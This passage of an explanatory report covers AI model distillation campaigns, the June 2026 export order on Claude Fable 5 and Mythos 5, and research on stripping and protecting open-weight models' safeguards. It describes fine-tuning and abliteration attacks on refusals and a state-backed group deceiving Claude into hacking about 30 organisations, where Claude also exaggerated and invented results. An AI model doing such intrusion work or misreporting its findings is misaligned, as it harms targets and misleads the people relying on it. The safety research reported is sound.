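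The point about cost is correct but proves little, since DeepSeek had said from the start that its figure covered only the final training run. The agencies trace DeepSeek's organised campaigns to late 2024, and V3 came out that December, so the campaigns had little time to affect it. Distillation also cannot explain V3's design, which uses only a fraction of the model's weights for each token and is a large part of why it was cheap to train.

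Anthropic claims more moderately that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. The first claim is plausible but hard to test. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably depends on the skill it targets and the lab's ability to use the data. The chip argument applies much more to building the underlying model than to distillation, which can take very little computing, as the *s1* experiment showed.

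Reuters found a more direct sign in November. Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, distillation had been speeding Z.AI up. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and in the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model that the company says matches models three or four times its size.

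Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would mostly affect the smaller updates that Chinese labs release between flagship models. These updates depend on post-training, the refinement a model gets after its basic training. He expects limits on rented computing to hurt the flagships more. Moonshot thinks its interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The new limits on rented computing took effect on 19 November, so any slowdown in 2027 will have at least two possible causes. The evidence so far fits Chan's account fairly well. Distillation seems to save Chinese labs time and money late in development, after they have done the expensive work of building a capable base model.

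### Washington's response

The US government complained about distillation for most of 2026, but no penalty for it has become public. Kratsios set out the accusation in a memo on 23 April. He also predicted that distilled models might not hold up over time as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

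The government had prepared to put DeepSeek on the Entity List because of its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The White House held back before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. In the September advisory, the agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. In November, the United States blacklisted seven Asian companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary, on grounds related to chips.

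Existing law is poorly suited to the problem. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial. Just Security therefore recommends starting with Entity List designations, then sanctioning the executives and resellers involved, and finally blocking the companies' dealings with the American financial system. An Entity List designation would make it harder for a company to buy chips, but it wouldn't stop an employee from opening another false account. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

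It is also hard to say exactly which conduct was wrong. Distillation is legal, and American developers trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without asking its owners. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the resulting argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. The false identities and stolen payment cards are the clearest part of the case, because using them would be fraud whatever the accounts were for.

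### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A user can also lie to the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group, which it designated GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state, so these users should not have had access for any purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators told Claude it was doing defensive security testing, then gave it an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke into systems and sorted the stolen data, while humans intervened at a few decision points.

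The campaign succeeded against only a small number of its targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. But their false story worked because it was plausible, since companies do pay testers to attack their systems and the individual steps look much the same whether or not the owner has agreed. Anthropic would have had to know who the tester was and whether each target had consented, and the request contains neither fact.

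### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government went well beyond any company's terms of service by placing the first export control on named AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

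On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

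The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that other companies had also warned the department.

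Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that this bypass was narrow, meaning it worked for particular requests but didn't open up everything the safeguards block. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent all such bypasses, so if one were enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, nobody could release new models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic is the company with the most to lose, but others could repeat the test.

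The order also didn't match the problem, because it applied only to foreign nationals, and an American criminal could get around Fable 5's safeguards in the same way. The general shutdown did cover Americans, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

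In a letter quoted by Mint, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic separately promised designated government agencies earlier access to its most capable new models to test before release.

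The commitment on future releases may matter more than the 18-day ban, because it gives officials a say over models that no published rule covers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the lack of a set process for government approval the main lesson. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need their own controls on the nationality of AI users.

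Users in allied countries had no say in the order. Woodward and Rogoyski, who consider it from a cyber defence perspective, stress that businesses and governments there lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that any country relying on foreign models for its cyber defence now has to plan for losing them within days, even if it is an American ally. They don't think this is an emergency yet, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, but they expect the risk to grow as models improve.

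### Loose checks, strict checks and vetted access

Anthropic's ordinary checks let in thousands of false accounts during the distillation campaigns, while the June order shut out all the legitimate users of two models. Better detection would help with both problems, but when nearly all users are honest, even a very accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a service has 100 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts will be honest.

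The developer can ask those users for more proof of identity, which is a nuisance but gives them a chance to clear themselves. The American agencies suggested in September that developers could instead subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This would spoil a distiller's training data, but The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. That would be a bad way to treat a hospital or an engineer who relies on the answers.

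Impostors exploit the same checks that make access easy for small users. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts had most often come through those routes. Real students and two-person start-ups now have to prove more about themselves, although they have less evidence to offer than a bank does.

Vetted access is a compromise in which the developer offers everyone a version with strong safeguards and reserves a less restricted one for organisations it has checked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow this pattern. To leave a margin for error, Fable 5's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless and pass them to an older model. A security team that needs Mythos 5 must be an approved partner.

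Restricting a model to approved users seems to work better against distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. A developer with few customers can learn what each one normally does and call somebody when that changes. But people who haven't been approved can still get hold of an approved organisation's login. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April included a person with an Anthropic contractor's credentials.

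Anthropic wants to extend vetted access to biology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Over 30 days it found about 35 research projects on its service connected with institutions of states it considers adversaries. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. Some of the users had exploited arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no customer data. The company concludes that it needs to know which institution a user belongs to and to keep usage records long enough to spot abuse. It now requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which it admits is a real drawback because some customers don't want an AI company storing their work.

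Vetting also takes staff and time, so it favours large organisations with a compliance department. Somebody also has to decide who counts as trustworthy. On 26 June the US government made that decision and approved only American organisations. When it lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski want smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access before the next such order, and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. No foreign government can switch those models off, though they are some months behind the best hosted ones.

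## How easily can new users undo a model's safeguards?

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from retraining it. Before releasing these models, developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can reverse much of that training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make.

### What refusal training changes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. In refusal training, which comes later and is much shorter, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds to them but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that won't discuss a poison still has the chemistry in its weights, so a little training in the opposite direction can make it answer again.

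Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) builds on a 2024 finding that refusal corresponds to an identifiable pattern in the weights, and that removing it reliably stops a model from refusing. Hobbyists call models altered this way "abliterated". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, found that abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

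Users can also weaken refusals by accident. When a company fine-tunes a model on material from its own field, the new version often refuses far fewer harmful requests, even if the material is harmless. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* proposes a repair that copies the refusal pattern back from the original model. A hospital might want to repair its model this way, but someone who removed the safeguards on purpose would have no reason to.

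In the best-known demonstration of this fragility, in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that this took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Another group undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

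Those models are now obsolete, but the weakness remains. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that training on a few dozen examples could still remove safeguards within minutes, and that existing protections against tampering were insufficient.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of how dangerous a model has become, because a model can stop refusing and still give a harmless answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts both by looking for an explicit refusal and by having another model judge whether the response was safe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses, and in 92 per cent of these the model had not explicitly refused but the judge rated the response safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions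 also generally complied more often than they produced anything harmful. A drop in refusals from 95 to 5 per cent after fine-tuning therefore probably overstates the harm.

Some models have few safeguards to undo. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* left out one of Mistral's small open-weight models because it refused only 16 to 18 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests before anyone had altered it.

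### Willingness and ability

A malicious user can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals so that it uses knowledge it already has, which takes little computing power. Fine-tuning a model to do something it couldn't do before takes suitable training material, expertise and much more computing power, and it may not work.

Many people who want a model that refuses fewer requests can use one that someone else has already altered. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public. According to Gomes, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and users were increasingly uploading altered versions of existing ones. Some alterations that undo what a developer built in are benign. The American company Perplexity, for example,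 retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of its two versions for harmful use, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with it. Earlier releases usually came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe prompts, but those figures describe only the unaltered model.

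The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe prompts to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to improve its biology skills with specialist material and practice using a web browser, and its hacking skills with security puzzles from competitions.

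They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by persuading the public version to comply.

The fine-tuned model improved a lot in biology, mainly because it no longer refused and could use the browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it to do that. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about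 as well as o3 on average.

The fine-tuning did very little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the small gains were within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which training on security puzzles didn't fix. On simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

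OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned version stayed below "High" in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also judged that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models, and this judgment contributed to the decision to release it.

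OpenAI tested its own model and wanted to release it, though it published the method and its limits in unusual detail. The training dataset was fairly small, the supporting software was simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones, so a better-prepared attacker might get further. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models. Fine-tuning would probably have raised their scores, making gpt-oss's own contribution look even smaller but the danger from open-weight models in general look larger.

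Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing each release only with what is already available can miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each of ten new models is 5 per cent more capable than the best existing one. Each addition could seem negligible, but the tenth model would be 63 per cent more capable than the one that preceded the first. They therefore recommend also assessing the absolute level of risk, and they thought it possible that even small open-weight models would reach "High" if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

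The study suggests that a modified model's danger depends mostly on how capable the original was. A developer that relies on refusals to make a very capable open-weight model safe therefore protects the public only from people who don't try to remove them.

### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a much stronger model less than a year later. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights.

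K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into the test network, so a malicious user apparently would not need to remove them to get the model to attempt cyberattacks. Because the testers did not fine-tune the model, the result does not show how well its safeguards resist tampering.

K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

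| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The one complete attack is the most worrying result for defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included, so K3 would probably score lower against a real company.

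The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. The table therefore shows how far K3 trails in ability, which matters for judging the technological race, but not which model would be more useful to a criminal. If the closed model's filters block most of the criminal's requests, the weaker model that attempts them all may be more useful.

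Moonshot later published K3's weights under its own licence, so other companies can run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3's size makes it harder to modify, because it needs dozens of chips just to run, and fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it. A hobbyist can't easily retrain it at home, but a company or a government can. The remaining gap in ability between open and closed models offers only temporary protection. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the gap in cyber ability shrank this year.

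### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

Meta's licence terms for Llama barred military, warfare and espionage uses, among others. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they built from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The researchers wanted ChatBIT to help gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to planning, training simulations and command decisions.

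Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could do little else, because it could not take back the weights and had no realistic prospect of enforcing its licence against the Chinese army. ChatBIT was not the only case. Researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker with military ties described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronic equipment from aircraft, and another paper described using Llama for police intelligence.

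A licence can still influence a company with assets and customers in a country whose courts will enforce it. Meta's terms also require any service with more than 700 million users to request a separate licence, and the few companies that large have lawyers who check such terms. But the users that a ban on military use most needs to stop have the least to fear from a lawsuit. Developers can also change their licence terms when their interests change. Within days of the news about ChatBIT, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

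The case is much weaker evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military. In their paper, the researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether anybody was using the tool. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its abilities. Meta dismissed the underlying model as outdated, according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*.

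Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used for pretraining, which Meta had already done. A hundred thousand examples are plenty to teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answer. But they are unlikely to make a weak model good at strategy, so Pineau's doubt about ChatBIT's value is reasonable, even if the number of records doesn't prove it.

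### Who answers for a modified model?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. The Act recognises that fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but doesn't specify when the person who fine-tunes it becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to clarify this.

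Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

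A modifier who passes the test has to document only the changes and the new training data, not the whole model. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, so the modifier must also meet the extra duties for such models. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

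Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 4.9 trillion more to reach a third. Fine-tuning it on 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated ten times, would use 500,000 tokens, about one ten-millionth of that amount. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications are among those that need the least compute.

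The European Commission could in principle close some of this gap without new legislation. Its general test mentions systemic risk as well as compute, so a regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards is a significant change, however little compute it took. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Neither the test nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

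A more direct approach, described in a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own research service, is to test how the altered model's behaviour differs from the original's. The report also says it is hard to decide how much difference makes a new model, and calls for experiments to check whether compute predicts such changes at all. A compute test is much easier to apply, but it mostly fails to measure the changes in behaviour that matter here.

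The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible even though somebody else made the change. This probably doesn't apply if the modifier sells the model under its own name. Orrick advises providers to protect themselves by contract, for instance by requiring customers to report modifications and pay any resulting fines.

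Such contracts suit a business that knows its customers much better than a developer that lets anyone download its weights. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork, but only if their licence lets users modify the model. The Commission allows reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses. To qualify, a developer may therefore have to permit changes it can't observe, and it may still be responsible for them if Orrick's reading is right.

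The Commission has been firmer about the original developer's safeguards. A developer can't keep a highly capable model out of the systemic-risk category by arguing that they make it safe. They count only as part of what the developer must do to manage the risk. This fits the evidence on fine-tuning, since a model keeps its abilities after someone removes its refusals.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on discussions with companies about compliance. Other laws may also apply to people who modify models. Gomes points out that a company deploying an altered model can be liable for a defective product, and that criminal law applies to people who use such a model to cause harm.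 These laws give businesses a reason to be careful, but someone who uploads an altered model anonymously may be impossible to find.

### Is hosted fine-tuning any safer?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models doesn't address the underlying problem, because hosted models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning. The 2023 experiment supports this, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights never left OpenAI. Gomes adds that restrictions may push people towards foreign providers and informal channels with less supervision. Restrictions would also remove one of the few practical ways to adapt AI to local needs in countries that can't afford to train their own models.

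The usual reply is that the host keeps the weights and can intervene. It can inspect the training examples before using them and test the altered model before the customer gets access. It can also keep running separate filters, which can block a dangerous answer even if fine-tuning has removed every refusal. If the host discovers abuse later, it can shut the altered model down. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can withdraw access, though it was responding to a government order, not a customer's fine-tuning.

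Inspecting the examples is the least reliable of these measures, because even harmless material can weaken refusals. Danny Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a customer could also disguise harmful training so that every example looked innocent. Testing the finished model catches accidental damage more easily than deliberately hidden damage, because the host may not know which requests bring out the harmful behaviour. Monitoring also depends on knowing who the customer is, and the distillation campaigns against Claude showed how easily a banned customer can return under another name.

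A host can respond to these weaknesses in ways that the publisher of an open-weight model can't. When researchers find a new way to defeat the checks, the host can change the checks for every customer at once, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* describes the problem as common to hosted and open-weight models but "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public".

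Gomes is right that restricting open weights would not solve the fine-tuning problem, and a host that doesn't check fine-tuning loses most of its advantage over open release. But for a model that could do serious harm, the ability to withdraw it matters a great deal. The host keeps the altered weights, so a banned customer who returns has to get the harmful training past the checks again. Someone who has altered a downloaded model can keep using it and give copies to others.

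## Can a model be built to resist modification?

Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary safeguards, but a developer might be able to build a model that is hard to retrain for harmful use. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning or other changes to its weights. In practice, it means how much data, computing power and skill someone needs to restore an ability that the developer blocked.

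Making tampering more expensive than training a comparable model from scratch adds no protection, because an attacker who could pay for the tampering could train a model instead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers only attackers whose budgets are far smaller than the cost of that training. It also requires the protected model to stay useful, since a developer could make any model safe by overwriting its weights with noise.

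Researchers usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training software runs the model on a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights.

### A rating covers only the attacks that testers tried

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares claims about model safeguards to burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't imply that the safe would survive an hour, or a tool that isn't on the list. Claims about models need similar limits, but the range of possible attacks is much wider, since anyone with the weights can change them in any way. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change the weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or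 internal states with far fewer resources.

Defences also tend to do better when their developers test them than when outsiders do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of earlier work, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences hold for only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

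### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR, which simulates the attack before a model is released. They applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. A model converts the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The researchers first trained the model to make these numbers random when it processed hazardous material, which suppressed its knowledge of the subject.

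They then ran 750 rounds of training. In each one, the software simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, and measured how well the attacked versions handled hazardous text. It then adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would recover less of this ability, while penalising changes in how the model processed ordinary text. The defence worked throughout the simulated attack when the goal was to make the attacked model uncertain about every next word. When the goal was instead to make its predictions as wrong as possible, the model made huge errors for the first few steps and then recovered.

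They tested the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent. The table compares TAR with two earlier methods of removing knowledge.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology, before attacks | Hazardous biology, average after 26 attacks | Other subjects, before attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
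| RMU (earlier method) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU (earlier method) | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR resisted tampering far better than the earlier methods, though the model scored nearly 13 percentage points lower on other subjects. A version of TAR that protected the model's refusals instead of suppressing its knowledge improved resistance much less. After tampering, 64 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model.

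Qi and colleagues then used the original code to repeat some of the attacks on the biology version. They ran three attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. The results reported in the TAR paper fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of each attack restored the model's score to over 60 per cent. Slightly different training settings made the attack succeed consistently. The defence seems to have worked largely by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable, and an attacker could avoid that instability.

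Bypassing the protection on an earlier release of the model didn't require retraining. Putting the same questions in a chat format and reading the model's full answers raised its score from chance to more than 45 per cent. A later release fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Average scores also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the TAR paper, in which 20 of the 28 attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the current one claims hundreds.

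### Why removed knowledge comes back

Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a finished model "unlearning". Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has really lost some information, training it on material that doesn't contain that information shouldn't bring it back. By this test, neither of the defences they examined had removed much. When they retrained a model protected by one defence, TAR, on the harmless text it was supposed to retain, its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. Training a model protected by the other, RepNoise, on just 100 harmless examples made it answer many of the harmful requests it had been refusing.

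This is probably because these methods, like refusal training, only block access to the knowledge and leave it in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an argument that safety fine-tuning acts as a "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities.

Hossain and colleagues tested this weakness more systematically, though they measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests, not what the models knew. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and searched for the most effective settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance and quality, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general knowledge score. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. TAR lowered the score under the most effective attack by 0.12, but the protected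 model's general knowledge score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones. Defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used little training and only 2 per cent harmful data. In the best case, a defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who sets out to remove the safeguards.

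### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can instead remove dangerous texts from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

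The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, although such tests could miss subtler effects of discarding so much data.

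The attack still used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is good training data. The biology, chemistry and hacking material and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

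Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model. This is reassuring only if the person can understand the text without help, since language models are good at explaining difficult texts.

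OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. But after Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model and gave it a web browser, it beat human experts on one set of biology questions.

Filtering works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge of a particular laboratory technique comes from a small number of documents, and a model that hasn't been trained on them can't easily guess it. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text didn't consistently protect models against fine-tuning. Hacking may be even harder to address by filtering, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with whether models can learn dangerous abilities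 from harmless data that passes the filter.

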